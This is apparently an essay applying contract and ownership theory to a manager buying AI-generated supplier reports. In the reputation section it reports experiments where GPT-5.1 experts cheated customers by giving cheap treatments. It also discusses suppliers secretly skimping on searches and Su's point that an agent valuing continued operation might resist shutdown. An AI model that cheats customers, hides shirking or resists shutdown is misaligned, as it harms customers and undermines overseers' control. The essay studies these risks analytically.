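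Baker and colleagues think Lincoln Electric, a maker of welding equipment, fits this pattern. Its workers earned about half their pay from piece rates and the other half from a yearly bonus based on their supervisors' ratings of qualities such as dependability and cooperation. The bonuses took about half of the company's profit before tax and bonuses, so withholding them must have been tempting. But the piece rates helped make the workers more than twice as productive as the industry average, and withholding the bonuses would have put that productivity at risk. IBM, by contrast, dropped its informal promise of lifetime employment when its prospects worsened. These case studies fit the model, but Baker and colleagues don't claim that they test it.

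Better checks on links and figures make the manager's promise to reward relevance more credible if a report that satisfied only the formal checks would be useless to her. They make the promise less credible once such a report would be good enough to use.

### Vague terms and honest disagreement

Bernheim and Whinston argued in 1998 that when a court can't verify some aspects of performance, it is often best to leave other aspects out of the contract, even ones a court could verify. For example, a contract for exactly one report a month at a fixed price gives the manager no way to respond to a careless report. If the contract lets her choose each month how many reports to order, she can order fewer after a careless one.

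Baker and colleagues study a similar arrangement in which the parties agree on what to measure but not on how much to pay for it. The manager could count the citations, read the report, and set a generous rate if the citations reflect real research or a low rate if they are padding. This removes the distortion in the measure, but she will be tempted to call every citation padding. A guaranteed minimum rate limits how much she can withhold, but it also means she pays for some padding.

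*Relational Incentive Contracts* (Levin, 2003) shows that the best informal agreement can often keep the same terms in every period, and that when effort is hidden it needs only two levels of pay. The principal can credibly promise only a limited range of payments, and using the two ends of that range gives the strongest incentive. The manager should therefore promise one worthwhile bonus for a good report instead of a finely graded scale from 0 to 60.

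So far, both parties have agreed about quality and only the manager's honesty was in doubt. But she may think a report is muddled when the supplier thinks it is clear. The supplier can't distinguish a lie from a difference of opinion, so it can't punish only the lies. Her verdict is believable only if she doesn't gain by giving a bad one. Levin's contract removes that gain by ending the relationship after a bad verdict, so she loses a supplier she might have preferred to keep.

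MacLeod (2003), in *Optimal Contracting with Subjective Evaluation*, finds that the principal should use bonuses rather than the threat of dismissal, and that pay should vary less than it would with verifiable measures. *Subjective Evaluation Contracts for Overconfident Workers* (2022) explains that in MacLeod's contract the worker's pay depends only on the firm's evaluation. For the firm to report honestly, its cost must be the same whatever it reports, so after a bad evaluation some of the money has to go to someone other than the worker.

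The manager could set aside 40 for every report and give it to the supplier if she is satisfied and to a charity if she isn't. She would then save nothing by complaining, but if she wrongly rejects one good report in ten, the supplier still loses an average of 4 per good report. Such payments to third parties are rare in practice, perhaps because once she rejects a report, both sides would rather split the 40 between themselves. It is more practical to order the same report from two suppliers and promise a fixed bonus for the better one. She has to pay one of them the bonus, so she can't save money by disparaging both, but she has to buy two reports.

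Disagreement is harder to manage when the agent is the expert. MacLeod and Tan (2016), in a paper also called *Optimal Contracting with Subjective Evaluation*, find that contracts are much more complex to design when the agent's own information affects its pay. They give physicians and financial advisers as examples of such agents. An AI research agent resembles them because it may have read hundreds of pages that the manager hasn't.

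### Reputation and the price of honesty

Most customers of an AI company pay the listed price rather than negotiate bonuses, and leave if they are dissatisfied. Klein and Leffler explained in 1981 how the threat of leaving can keep a seller honest, even if no court could establish the quality of what it sells. The price has to exceed the cost of good work by enough that the seller would lose more from a customer's departure than it would gain by cheating.

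Suppose the supplier earns a margin of $m$ on each honest report and can save $g$ by secretly using a cheaper model. The manager orders one report a month and discovers a bad one with probability $d$, in which case she leaves for good. An honest supplier's stream of profits is worth $m(1+r)/r$ today. If it always cheats, it earns $m+g$ each month until she finds out, which is worth $(m+g)(1+r)/(r+d)$. Honesty pays if

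$$m\ge\frac{r\,g}{d}$$

In the earlier example of such a switch, $g$ was $1.20 a report. At an interest rate of 1 percent a month, the supplier needs a margin of 1.2 cents if the manager always notices bad work, 12 cents if she notices it one time in ten, and $1.20 if she notices it one time in a hundred. The supplier's margin in that example was 50 cents, which is enough to keep it honest if she notices at least 2.4 percent of bad reports.

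A customer should therefore be suspicious of a price that leaves no margin, because the supplier would lose no profit if the customer left. Klein and Leffler also asked why competitors don't cut prices until the margin disappears. They answered that firms spend the margin on things that would be worthless if they lost their customers, such as brand advertising, and that this spending reassures buyers.

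Reputation can work better for AI than for human analysts, because one supplier serves many customers with copies of the same model, so a bad report to one customer is evidence about the reports the others receive. Levin compares promises that a firm makes to its whole workforce with separate promises to individual employees, and finds that promises to everyone may increase motivation but make changes more difficult. Something similar probably applies to customers. If a thousand customers share their experiences, a supplier that cheats one risks its profits from all of them, but it also can't easily change its service for one without alarming the rest.

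Reputation can also motivate an agent whose ability is still unknown. Holmstrom studied these *career concerns* in managers. A manager whose pay doesn't depend on this year's results still works hard if future employers will judge his ability by them. The effect fades as employers learn how able he is. Suppose ability is fixed and varies as much across managers as luck does from year to year. Then the first year's result moves employers' estimate of his ability by half the gap between that result and what they expected, and the tenth year's result moves it by only one eleventh of the gap.

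By this logic, an AI supplier would take the most care just after releasing a new model, while customers are still forming an opinion. Later it could run fewer searches for each report, and customers might attribute a few weak reports to chance. There is no evidence here that suppliers do this, but the possibility gives the manager a reason to keep comparing reports after she has settled on a model.

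### When the buyer never learns the quality

The formula for the margin breaks down when $d$ is zero, because no price then makes honesty more profitable than cheating. In 1973, Darby and Karni described the quality of such purchases as a matter of credence, meaning that the buyer has to take it on trust, and economists now call these purchases *credence goods*. For example, a patient whose pain goes away after an operation may never learn whether she needed the operation.

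The search for contrary evidence is largely a credence good. If the parts maker does well, the manager never discovers that the agent missed a lawsuit. The supplier then builds its reputation on relevance and clarity, which she can see, and has a reason to take effort away from the search. This is the multitask problem again, except that the incentive is the manager's goodwill instead of a bonus.

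Economists have tested such markets in the laboratory for years, and two recent papers test language models in the same game. A customer is equally likely to have a big or a small problem, and only the expert knows which. An expensive treatment costs the expert 6 and solves either problem, while a cheap treatment costs 2 and solves only the small problem. A solved problem is worth 10 to the customer, and a customer who stays out of the market receives 1.6.

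In Erlei and Meub's *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.1 played all four experts and all four customers in each market. In one-round markets with no rules, customers nearly always stayed away unless the experts were told to maximise the combined payoff. When experts had a legal duty to solve the customer's problem, every customer took part.

In other markets the same agents met for 16 rounds. In some of these, customers could recognise each expert from earlier rounds, which made reputation possible. Erlei and Meub compared the results with an older experiment on people:

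| Experts | Big problems given the cheap treatment: anonymous experts | Recognisable experts | Customer's profit per round: anonymous experts | Recognisable experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 73% | 64% | 1.21 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.1 with no stated objective | 100% | 87% | 1.61 | 2.87 |
| GPT-5.1 told to maximise its own payoff | 100% | 100% | 2.50 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.1 told to care only about fairness | 2% | 5% | 5.55 | 4.42 |
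| GPT-5.1 told to maximise the combined payoff | 6% | 3% | 6.23 | 6.42 |

Reputation had much less effect than the instructions. Among the experts who pursued their own payoff, it did not reduce cheating, and customers earned less than if they had stayed out of the market. This happened even though customers in this game can tell from their payoff when they have been cheated, since a problem remains unsolved only if it was big and the expert chose the cheap treatment. For a true credence good, we should expect reputation to have even less effect.

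The customers contributed to the problem by paying attention mostly to prices and returning to dishonest experts who were cheap. Experts with no stated objective ended up charging about 4.6 on average. At that price, an honest expert, whose costs average 4, earns 0.6 per customer, while one who always gives the cheap treatment earns 2.6. The manager should be careful about letting an AI agent choose her supplier if it focuses on price as these customers did.

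Rules that help people may fail with AI agents. In one study, when experts had to charge for the treatment they actually gave, human markets became more efficient, but markets of anonymous GPT-5.1 experts with no stated objective became much less efficient. The study tested only that model, which is no longer current, and ran 15 markets for each of the repeated conditions. Its prompts also told the agents to act as participants. Customers who were better at noticing incentives might have disciplined the experts more.

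In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, Erlei (2025) ran one-round markets with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and paid human participants. Where experts had no duty to solve the problem, people were less willing to approach an AI expert than a human one. Human experts could also hand their decisions to the AI and choose its objective. Most delegated, and a large share told it to maximise the combined payoff. Markets with this option did better than markets of people alone, but only when customers could see the chosen objective.

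Disclosure could thus achieve some of what reputation can't. But the experimenter guaranteed that each disclosed objective was the real one, whereas an AI supplier can publish its agent's instructions without proving that the agent follows them.

### Who has a future to lose

Informal bonuses and reputation both work because someone risks losing future business. A human analyst both does the work and bears that loss, but when an AI does the work, the loss may fall on another party.

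The supplier does stand to lose future business. It receives the money, plans ahead, and can change its models, search budgets and training. If the manager can tell good reports from bad ones, bonuses and reputation can motivate the supplier even if the agent is indifferent to her opinion.

A model version has much less at stake. It receives none of the revenue and may be withdrawn within months whether its reports are good or not. When it is replaced, what the manager learned about it may not be true of the new version. If a bad report is discovered two years later, the version that wrote it will probably be gone, so any penalty has to fall on the supplier.

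An agent with long-term memory might keep an account, a record of past jobs, and permissions it has earned. It could behave differently when these depend on its work, but only if its training has made it respond to prospects such as getting more work.

*Selection* is easily mistaken for such a response. Suppose the manager tries five models for a month and keeps the one whose reports she likes best. The reports improve because she has stopped using the worse models, even if no model has changed how it works. Selection can be well worth doing, but it can't produce a better report than the best available model would have written anyway. It also favours whatever impresses her, so she may keep a model that writes clearly but omits the lawsuit.

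She could test whether the agent responds to its prospects by using copies of the same model, all with memory. She would truthfully tell some copies that they will get more work and larger search budgets only if she rates their reports highly, and tell the others that a coin toss will decide. If the later reports are equally good in both groups, the agent isn't responding to its prospects. Planted lawsuits would show whether any improvement extends to the parts she can't see.

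In *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, Su (2026) tries to build such prospects into personal AI agents. The proposed system gives an agent a better model, more computing time or wider permissions based on its verified record. Su argues that a promise in a prompt is an incentive only if it changes what the agent can do or what it receives.

One of the paper's theorems concerns how much an agent must value future tasks to work hard on the present one. Suppose the agent receives a bonus of 10 for each success. Hard work succeeds 90 percent of the time and costs the agent 4, for an average gain of 5. Skimping succeeds 60 percent of the time and costs nothing, for an average gain of 6. The principal checks every result and permanently ends the bonuses after the first failure. According to the theorem, the agent works hard if it gives the next task at least 1/6 of the weight it gives the present one.

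This is too low because the formula assumes that skimping always leads to failure and hard work never does. Here, skimping raises the chance of failure only from 10 to 40 percent. If $\delta$ is the weight on the next task, hard work is worth $5/(1-0.9\delta)$ in total. Skimping once gains the agent 1 and costs it $0.3\,\delta$ times that total, so the agent works hard only if $\delta$ is at least 5/12, or about 0.42. The theorem's general lesson, that a longer future can make up for a weaker bonus, still holds.

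The only evidence that AI agents respond to the prospect of continued work comes from Su's simulation, which assumes that they do. The simulated agent follows a formula in which effort rises with the value of continuing. Even so, removing this link lowered the return on computing costs by just 0.1 percent. Su attributes this to the simulation's other incentives, which were already strong enough.

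The paper also reports 240 runs with two real language models on tasks such as finding a free slot in several calendars. Telling the agent in the prompt that its bonus and continued employment depended on success had no detectable effect on the success rate, which was 87 percent with the prompt and 90 percent without it. Sending the more valuable tasks to a larger model and allowing a second attempt at every task raised success from 90 to 100 percent, at almost five times the cost. This gain came from selection by the principal, so it doesn't show that either model tried harder. No real agent in the experiment had future work that depended on its results, and Su says the full system has yet to be tested on a live product.

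An agent built to respond to its prospects would create a new danger. Su points out that if an agent values continued operation, being shut down is a loss to it, and a capable agent might learn to protect itself. Su would limit this danger by giving new agents little authority and making them easy to reset. Carlier and Davidson doubted that self-enforcing contracts would work at all with very powerful AI. The manager avoids this danger if the supplier, rather than the agent, stands to lose future business, since she can switch suppliers without giving the agent any reason to resist.

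## Who should own and control the system that does the work

Even a supplier that wants to keep the manager's business will make some decisions she would have made differently. It may retire the model she has tested, or delete the records of its searches to save on storage. If the contract doesn't mention such a decision, the owner of the asset makes it. Economists call this power *residual control rights*, and they have a theory of who should have it.

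### Why it matters who the owner is

Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, distinguish specific rights over an asset, which a contract lists, from residual rights, which cover everything else. When a full list would be too long, one party can buy all the rights except the listed ones, which they call ownership. In their simplest example, a publisher orders a certain number of copies from a printer and then wants a second print run that the contract doesn't mention, and the owner of the press decides whether it happens.

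If the second run is worth more than it costs, the two parties will renegotiate and print it, regardless of who owns the press. But a printer who owns the press can refuse to print, and so gets more of the gain. Ownership therefore affects how much each party invests beforehand, because a party that expects a small share has less reason to prepare.

Moore, in *Introductory Remarks on Grossman and Hart, JPE, 1986*, gives a compact version of the calculation. Party 1 spends $x_1$ on something useful to the relationship, such as learning about the other's business. This brings it $u_1(x_1)$ if the two later agree to trade and $v_1(x_1)$ if they part, and $v_1$ depends on which assets it controls. The same goes for party 2. In the bargaining, each gets what it would have had alone plus half of the extra gain from trading, so party 1 ends up with

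$$v_1+\tfrac12\left(u_1+u_2-v_1-v_2\right)-x_1$$

and invests until $\tfrac12u_1'+\tfrac12v_1'=1$. The ideal would be $u_1'=1$. Since an investment adds less outside the relationship than inside it, both parties invest too little. Giving party 1 control of another asset raises $v_1'$ and hence its investment, but it takes the asset away from party 2, which then invests less.

Suppose the manufacturer's staff could spend 60 on learning how to brief and test a particular model, which would make its reports worth 100 more. The supplier's engineers could spend 50 on learning how parts makers disclose problems, which would add 80. Whoever controls the model can use it without the other's consent and keeps the full return on its own learning. The supplier would earn that return by selling its engineers' knowledge to other manufacturers. The party without control has to bargain for access and gets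 half the return on its learning.

| Who controls the model | Manufacturer's return on 60 | Supplier's return on 50 | Who invests | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | 50 | 80 | Supplier | 30 |
| Manufacturer | 100 | 40 | Manufacturer | 40 |
| Either, with a complete contract | Enough | Enough | Both | 70 |

Here the manufacturer should have control, because its investment is worth more. If the engineers' knowledge added 95, the supplier should have control, for a net gain of 45. If it added 120, the manufacturer should have control, because the supplier would invest for half of the 120 even without control.

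Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, define ownership as the power to exclude others from an asset. An employer can dismiss one worker and keep the machines and the other workers, while a dissatisfied customer can only stop dealing with the whole firm. In their main example, a chef on a yacht can spend 100 to learn a new cuisine, and the meals would be worth 240 to one tycoon and nothing extra to anyone else. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef later has to split the 240 with both the skipper and the tycoon. His third is 80, which is less than his cost, so he doesn't learn the cuisine. If the tycoon owns the yacht, he can replace the skipper, so the chef splits the 240 only with him. The chef's half is 120, so he learns the cuisine.

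### Could a clever contract replace ownership?

The manager and the supplier may both know how well the supplier prepared, even if no court does. Their contract could require both to tell a court what they know, and set payments so that each does best by telling the truth. In theory, contracts like this often achieve as much as a complete contract would, and then it doesn't matter who owns what.

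Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Two Remarks on the Property-Rights Literature*, point out that the theory of ownership relies on three assumptions: the parties can always renegotiate, exercising a property right brings the owner a private benefit, and nobody minds risk. Maskin and Tirole show that if the parties do mind risk, a contract can achieve the ideal result without allocating ownership. They also find conditions under which the best contract between two parties is joint ownership in which each has an option to sell its share, an arrangement the table above does not include.

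Renegotiation is the main difficulty for such contracts. If the contract fines both sides when their accounts conflict, they would rather cancel the fines and keep the money, just as they would rather split the money meant for charity after a bad report. The fines then don't deter lying. Segal (1999), in *Complexity and Renegotiation*, studies a buyer and a seller who know that only one of many possible future trades will be worthwhile. If they can't rule out renegotiation, then as the number of possible trades grows, even the best contract based on such reports does hardly better than negotiating the trade later. The manager is in a similar position because she doesn't know in advance which of a hundred questions about the parts maker will matter.

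In *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts*, Hart and Moore (1999) answered Maskin and Tirole with a model that they said gave incomplete contracts a rigorous foundation. Some 15 years later, though, Moore wrote that economists still had no watertight theory of why contracts are incomplete. He also warned that the predictions about who should own what can change radically under a different model of bargaining. Companies don't seem to use the elaborate contracts in practice, so the manager can reasonably assume that ownership matters. But she should put less trust in a calculation like the one in the table, which depends on an even split.

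### Employees, contractors and flat pay

Holmstrom and Milgrom base their theory of ownership on what can be measured instead of on bargaining. In this version of their linear model, a worker divides his attention between producing output, which the principal can measure with some error, and looking after an asset, whose change in value she can't measure. If he is an employee, the principal owns the asset and gains or loses when its value changes; if he is an independent contractor, he does.

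Their Proposition 2 assumes that doing some of both tasks is better than doing only one. An employee should then get flat pay, because any reward for output would draw all his attention away from the asset. A contractor profits from looking after his own asset and would otherwise favor it over output, so whenever contracting is the better choice, it includes a reward for output. If he didn't mind risk, paying him the full value of his output would lead him to choose the ideal plan. But a contractor bears the risk in both the measure of output and the asset's value, while an employee on flat pay bears neither. Employment is therefore better when output is hard to measure, the asset's value is unpredictable, or the worker is cautious.

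As evidence, Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research by Anderson and by Anderson and Schmittlein on companies that sell electronic components. Many employed their own salespeople in some districts and used independent representatives in others. The best predictor of an in-house sales force was how hard it was to measure each person's sales, for example because people sold in teams. The need for specific training, which theories based on investment in the relationship would emphasise, had no significant effect. Companies also tended to employ their own salespeople where work other than selling, such as promoting new products, mattered more.

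Fast-food franchising also fits the theory. McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30 percent of their restaurants at the time and franchised the rest. A franchisee kept at least 90 percent of sales, while the manager of a company-owned restaurant typically had no explicit incentive tied to sales or profit, although the restaurants were otherwise very similar. All this evidence is correlational. For the sales forces, Holmstrom and Milgrom also had to assume that the unmeasured asset was something like customers' goodwill.

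For AI, such an asset could be the notes an agent accumulates about parts makers from one report to the next. If the manufacturer owns the notes and pays the supplier by the measured quality of each report, the supplier has no reason to keep the notes accurate, so flat pay is safer. If the supplier owns the notes and can use them for other customers, it has its own reason to maintain them, and a strong reward for each report does less harm. But the manager may not want her competitors to benefit from those notes.

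### When a contractor cuts too much

Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, apply the theory of ownership to a government that needs a service and can either employ someone to run it or hire a contractor. The provider can put effort $e$ into cutting costs and effort $i$ into improving quality. Cutting costs saves $c(e)$ but lowers quality by $b(e)$. Improvements add $\beta(i)$, after their own costs. The contract is too vague to require or forbid any of this. The total gain is

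$$S(e,i)=c(e)-b(e)+\beta(i)-e-i$$

which is largest when $c'(e)-b'(e)=1$ and $\beta'(i)=1$.

A contractor owns the facility, so he can cut costs without asking and keep everything he saves. To be paid for an improvement he has to negotiate with the government, which takes half the gain. His choices satisfy

$$c'(e)=1,\qquad \tfrac12\beta'(i)=1$$

The lost quality, $b(e)$, has dropped out. He cuts costs too much and improves quality too little.

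An employee needs approval for both kinds of change, so he bargains over what a cost cut is worth after the damage it does. But the government could also replace him and still use part of his ideas. If only a share $\lambda$ of the gain depends on keeping him, and he gets half of that share, his choices satisfy

$$\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\left[c'(e)-b'(e)\right]=1,\qquad \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\beta'(i)=1$$

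He takes the damage into account, but does too little of everything. Write $e_E,i_E$ for the employee's choices and $e_C,i_C$ for the contractor's. The work should stay in-house when $S(e_E,i_E)>S(e_C,i_C)$, which one can rearrange as

$$\left[c(e_E)-b(e_E)-e_E\right]-\left[c(e_C)-b(e_C)-e_C\right]>\left[\beta(i_C)-i_C\right]-\left[\beta(i_E)-i_E\right]$$

The left side is what the government gains by avoiding the contractor's excessive cost cutting. The right side is what it loses because an employee makes fewer improvements.

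For a numerical example, let $c(e)=20\sqrt e$, $\beta(i)=20\sqrt i$ and $\lambda=\tfrac12$, and suppose that each unit saved destroys a fixed amount of quality.

| Quality lost per unit saved | Provider | Costs saved | Change in quality | Total gain after effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Contractor | 200 | +60 | 135 |
| 0.2 | Employee | 40 | +42 | 72 |
| 0.8 | Contractor | 200 | −60 | 15 |
| 0.8 | Employee | 10 | +42 | 46 |

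The contractor is cheaper in both cases, but delivers better quality than the employee in one and worse quality in the other. Hart and colleagues prove that contracting out always costs less but can raise or lower quality. In the example, the employee is the better choice once each unit of cost saved lowers quality by more than about 0.63 units. If the employee is irreplaceable ($\lambda=1$), the threshold is one third.

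The model assumes that a government employee is easier to replace than a contractor. A later paper, *Soft Budget Constraints and the Property Rights Theory of Ownership*, instead derives public managers' weak incentives from their lack of control rights, which makes it rational for the government to give them softer budgets.

### The case of prisons

Hart and colleagues wrote their model with prisons in mind. Private prisons in the United States were perhaps 10 percent cheaper per prisoner in the 1990s, mainly because they paid guards less. Contracts could cover many details, and the American Correctional Association's 463 standards for prisons included the number of meals and their calories. But most of the standards only required a prison to have a written policy, without specifying its content. The rules on the use of force were vague, and contractors had wide discretion over the quality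 of guards.

The State of Tennessee compared one private prison with two public ones over 15 months. It rated all three highly, which made the cheaper private prison look like a good deal. However, the private prison reported 214 injuries to prisoners and staff, compared with 21 and 51 at the public ones. It also reported 30 uses of force, compared with 4 and 6. The state put less weight on these figures because the prisons may have reported incidents differently.

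The company ESMOR won a contract to run an immigrant detention centre in New Jersey by bidding well below a competitor, partly because it planned to pay its staff less. The contract specified the types of workers ESMOR had to hire, but the company found it could comply by hiring people who had guarded goods in warehouses. In June 1995 the detainees rioted, and the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone.

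The ESMOR case supports the model only in part. ESMOR exploited a gap in the contract by hiring the warehouse guards, but it also gave its guards less training than the contract required, and the government did little to enforce the terms. A more complete contract would not have solved those problems. Hart and colleagues acknowledge that there was no systematic evidence on quality. They conclude that there is a plausible theoretical case against private prisons, and that the case against privatizing maximum-security prisons is stronger because guards' use of force matters most there.

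Hart and colleagues recommend contractors for garbage collection, where carelessness does little lasting damage. They also recommend them for weapons, which need a lot of innovation and which the buyer can test against the specification to limit harmful cost cutting. An AI research service also needs innovation, but its contract leaves a lot open, as a prison contract does. A supplier can save money by running fewer searches without breaking any term, and the manufacturer bears the consequences. Competition would correct this if customers could judge quality, as Hart and colleagues note, but the manager can judge only the parts she can see.

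### Hosted, customised and self-run systems

The AI agent owns neither the computer it runs on nor the notes it keeps, so the choice of owner is between the manufacturer and the supplier. Suppose the manager is considering three arrangements: a hosted service that the supplier sells to everyone, a version of the same model that the supplier has trained further on the manufacturer's past reports, and an open model, whose weights (the numbers that training has set) anyone can download and run. When the contract is silent, control mostly follows whoever runs the computers:

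| What someone must control | Hosted service | Customised model on the supplier's computers | Open model on the manufacturer's computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | Supplier | Supplier | Manufacturer, within the licence |
| Search logs and notes | Supplier, apart from what it shows or exports | Supplier, though the manufacturer can keep its own examples | Manufacturer |
| Changing or retiring the model | Supplier | Supplier | Manufacturer |
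| Retraining | Supplier | Supplier, perhaps at the manufacturer's request | Manufacturer, if it has the skills |
| Stopping a job | Either | Either | Manufacturer |

By customising the model, the manufacturer gains hardly any more control than it has with the standard service, but it has more to lose. It has paid for examples and corrections that are useful mainly with this model, and the supplier can raise the price once that money is spent. The manufacturer is in an even weaker position than the chef, because he can withhold the skill in his head, while the manufacturer's corrections end up in weights that the supplier holds.

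How much the manufacturer gains from learning to use the agent also depends on how many companies' consent it needs. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) reports that companies that sell agents largely get their models from other companies or build on open ones. If the manufacturer needs the consent of both the agent's seller and the model's developer, it may keep only a third of the gain. In the earlier example, it would spend 60 and get back 33. An agent that can switch between models avoids this problem because the developer can be replaced, just as the tycoon's power to replace the skipper helped the chef.

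The manager may not need to own anything if a few specific rights are enough. Grossman and Hart give the example of a power station that burns coal from a neighbouring mine. The station could buy the mine or contract for the right to choose where the mine digs. A contract works well for any one right, and ownership is better only when many different rights might matter. For the supplier report, the manager could ask for the full search log, advance notice of any change of model, and a copy of the agent's notes in a form that another system can read. A court could enforce each of these, but she could not list everything the supplier might do to save computing time.

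A clause about keeping an old AI model available must also specify who decides. Moore describes an earlier economic model by Grossman and Hart that fits this case because it has no renegotiation, and a supplier with thousands of customers on standard terms will rarely renegotiate with one of them. Suppose the manufacturer pays 50 more if the supplier keeps the old version running for another year. If the manufacturer decides, it considers only whether the extra year is worth more than 50 to it, and if the supplier decides, it considers only whether the year would cost it less than 50.

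| Value to the manufacturer | Cost to the supplier | Worth continuing? | If the supplier decides | If the manufacturer decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 60 | Yes | Stops | Continues |
| 60 | 90 | No | Stops | Continues |
| 40 | 30 | Yes | Continues | Stops |

Whether the manufacturer or the supplier should have the right to decide whether to retire a tested model depends on the case. If losing the model would often cost the manufacturer more than the supplier saves by retiring it, the manufacturer should have that right.

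### Where the comparison with ownership breaks down

Model weights are an exception to what Moore calls a hard fact of physics, that "we can't both control the same assets", because they can be copied. If the manufacturer and the supplier in the first example each had a copy, both would invest and produce the full gain of 70. An open model comes close to this. A company that sells a hosted model has good reason not to hand out copies. A customer could resell or leak one, and the company would then earn less from its much larger investment in building the model.

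In Hart and Moore's theory, employees act partly in the owner's interest because they will later bargain with the owner over access to the asset. An AI agent doesn't bargain over access to its weights, so buying the weights won't make it more diligent. Ownership can still change how much the people around the agent invest, and it gives the owner the right to retrain the agent.

Owning a model also doesn't let the manager read its reasons. Grossman and Hart assume that a change of owner doesn't by itself make anything newly observable, although they add that the right to audit may be a residual right. Both points apply to the supplier report. If the manufacturer runs the system, it can keep a record of every query and every page the agent opened, which a hosted service might not show. But the manufacturer can't learn why the agent left out a lawsuit just by having the weights, which are a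 very long list of numbers. Gabison and Xian observe that monitoring an AI agent requires a design that lets the principal see and understand what the agent is doing.

More control can also bring more liability. Gabison and Xian explain that a principal can be liable for what an employee does at work but generally not for what an independent contractor does. Courts decide which one a worker is by looking at the contract and the degree of control. Gabison and Xian note that how far this applies to AI agents is unsettled, and that many scholars would treat an agent's failures as product defects instead. A manufacturer that runs its own agent may therefore bear more of the liability if the agent falsely reports that the parts maker isn't paying its debts.

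The main advantage of the manufacturer running the system itself is that it both pays for the computing and suffers from a missed lawsuit, so it has a reason to weigh one against the other. The person in charge of its computing budget may not have that reason unless weighing the two is part of the job. The main drawback is that the model may be weaker. Suppose the hosted agent finds 80 percent of serious lawsuits when the supplier lets it search properly and 20 percent when the supplier skimps, while an open model run by the manufacturer always searches properly and finds 60 percent. The hosted agent finds more lawsuits as long as the supplier skimps on fewer than one report in three.

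If the manager has split the job, she can choose a different arrangement for each part. Gathering data suits a hosted service, because she can check the figures, which leaves the supplier little room to cut quality unnoticed. The theory favours keeping the judgement job in-house, because hidden cost cutting does the most harm there. But a weaker model also does the most harm there, so I would run that job in-house only if the open model came close to the hosted one at finding planted lawsuits.

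## How much trustworthiness the unverifiable part requires

The search for contrary evidence depends partly on what the agent does when nobody can reward it, no matter who runs the system. A human analyst may search because he cares whether the manufacturer makes a good decision. Economists have modeled such *motivated agents* and shown how much a principal gains by finding one. The manager also has to decide how sure she must be that she has found one before she relies on the report.

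### Agents who care about the result

Besley and Ghatak (2005), in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, had in mind workers such as doctors, judges and soldiers, who often believe in the purpose of their organisation, or its mission. In their model, the agent chooses the probability $e$ that a project succeeds, at a cost to himself of $\tfrac12e^2$. Success is worth $\pi$ to the principal and $\theta$ to the agent, and she can add a bonus $b$. He therefore chooses $e=b+\theta$. He has no savings, so she can't charge him for the job, and before any fixed wage she keeps $(\pi-b)(b+\theta)$. This is largest at

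$$b=\frac{\pi-\theta}{2}$$

If the analyst cares more about success than the manager does, she pays him no bonus. In the table, success is worth 50 to the manager, and a success probability of $e$ costs the analyst $50e^2$. The last two columns extend the model to a result that nobody can verify, so she cannot offer a bonus for it.

| Value of success to the analyst | Best bonus | Chance of success | Manager keeps | Chance of success without a bonus | Manager keeps without a bonus |
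|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 25% | 6.25 | 0% | 0 |
| 20 | 15 | 35% | 12.25 | 20% | 10 |
| 40 | 5 | 45% | 20.25 | 40% | 20 |

With an analyst who doesn't care, the manager loses everything if she can't verify success. With the most motivated analyst she loses only 0.25.

In the table, the analysts with the smallest bonuses work hardest, although a larger bonus would make any one of them work harder. Comparing organisations could therefore wrongly suggest that bonuses reduce effort. Besley and Ghatak attribute this negative correlation entirely to differences in who works where. If an analyst has a good offer elsewhere, the manager has to match it. His motivation then lowers the bonus she pays, and he works no harder than an unmotivated analyst with the same offer.

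Motivation in this model depends on the match between agent and principal. A teacher who believes in religious education may work hard at a religious school and less hard at a secular one, even if the two schools are equally good. Competition between organisations with different missions helps people find one they believe in, which raises effort without higher bonuses. But staff who joined for one mission may resist a change to another.

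### When motives are hidden

Besley and Ghatak assume that everyone can see who cares about what. If the manager can't, the most motivated analyst in the table has a reason to hide his enthusiasm, since he would get a bonus of 25 instead of 5. *Signaling and Screening of Workers' Motivation* (Delfgaauw and Dur, 2005) finds that job seekers hide their enthusiasm when the firm has enough bargaining power. The 2007 version shows that a higher posted wage makes the firm more likely to fill the job but lowers applicants' average motivation, because it also attracts people who care less.

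A field experiment in Zambia suggests that good selection can overcome this problem. In *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?*, Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues (2020) report varying whether the material in a national recruitment drive for a new health care job emphasised career opportunities. Emphasising them attracted applicants who were less concerned with helping others on average, but this was true only among the less talented applicants. The additional talented applicants cared just as much about helping others, and they got the jobs.

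The health workers recruited with career opportunities also did better work. *Do-Gooders and Go-Getters* (Ashraf, Bandiera and Lee, 2015), an earlier version of the study, reported that they made 29 percent more household visits and held twice as many community meetings. The later version reported a 25 percent fall in child malnutrition. Workers chasing a target could raise the number of visits more easily than they could reduce malnutrition.

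None of this sorting happens with AI agents, because they don't apply for jobs or turn them down. A low price therefore won't screen out unsuitable ones. The supplier also has a strong incentive to exaggerate its agent's good intentions and no reason to hide them.

### Can pay crowd out motivation?

Besley and Ghatak treat motivation as fixed, so a bonus adds to it. Other researchers think a bonus can reduce it, an effect called *crowding out*. Richard Titmuss famously argued in 1970 that paying for blood would weaken people's wish to donate it.

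Psychologists have tested the idea in many experiments, typically by rewarding some people for an enjoyable task and then measuring how long they continue once the reward stops. Cameron and Pierce pooled 96 such studies in 1994 and found no general loss of interest. Deci, Koestner and Ryan pooled 128 in 1999 and concluded that tangible rewards do reduce interest. The two reviews partly agree, because Cameron and Pierce also found a small loss when people expected a reward just for doing the task.

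Crowding out would give the manager a second reason, besides the competition for the analyst's effort, to be careful about rewarding sourcing. Even an analyst with plenty of time might search less because the bonus has made him think of the report as a way to earn money.

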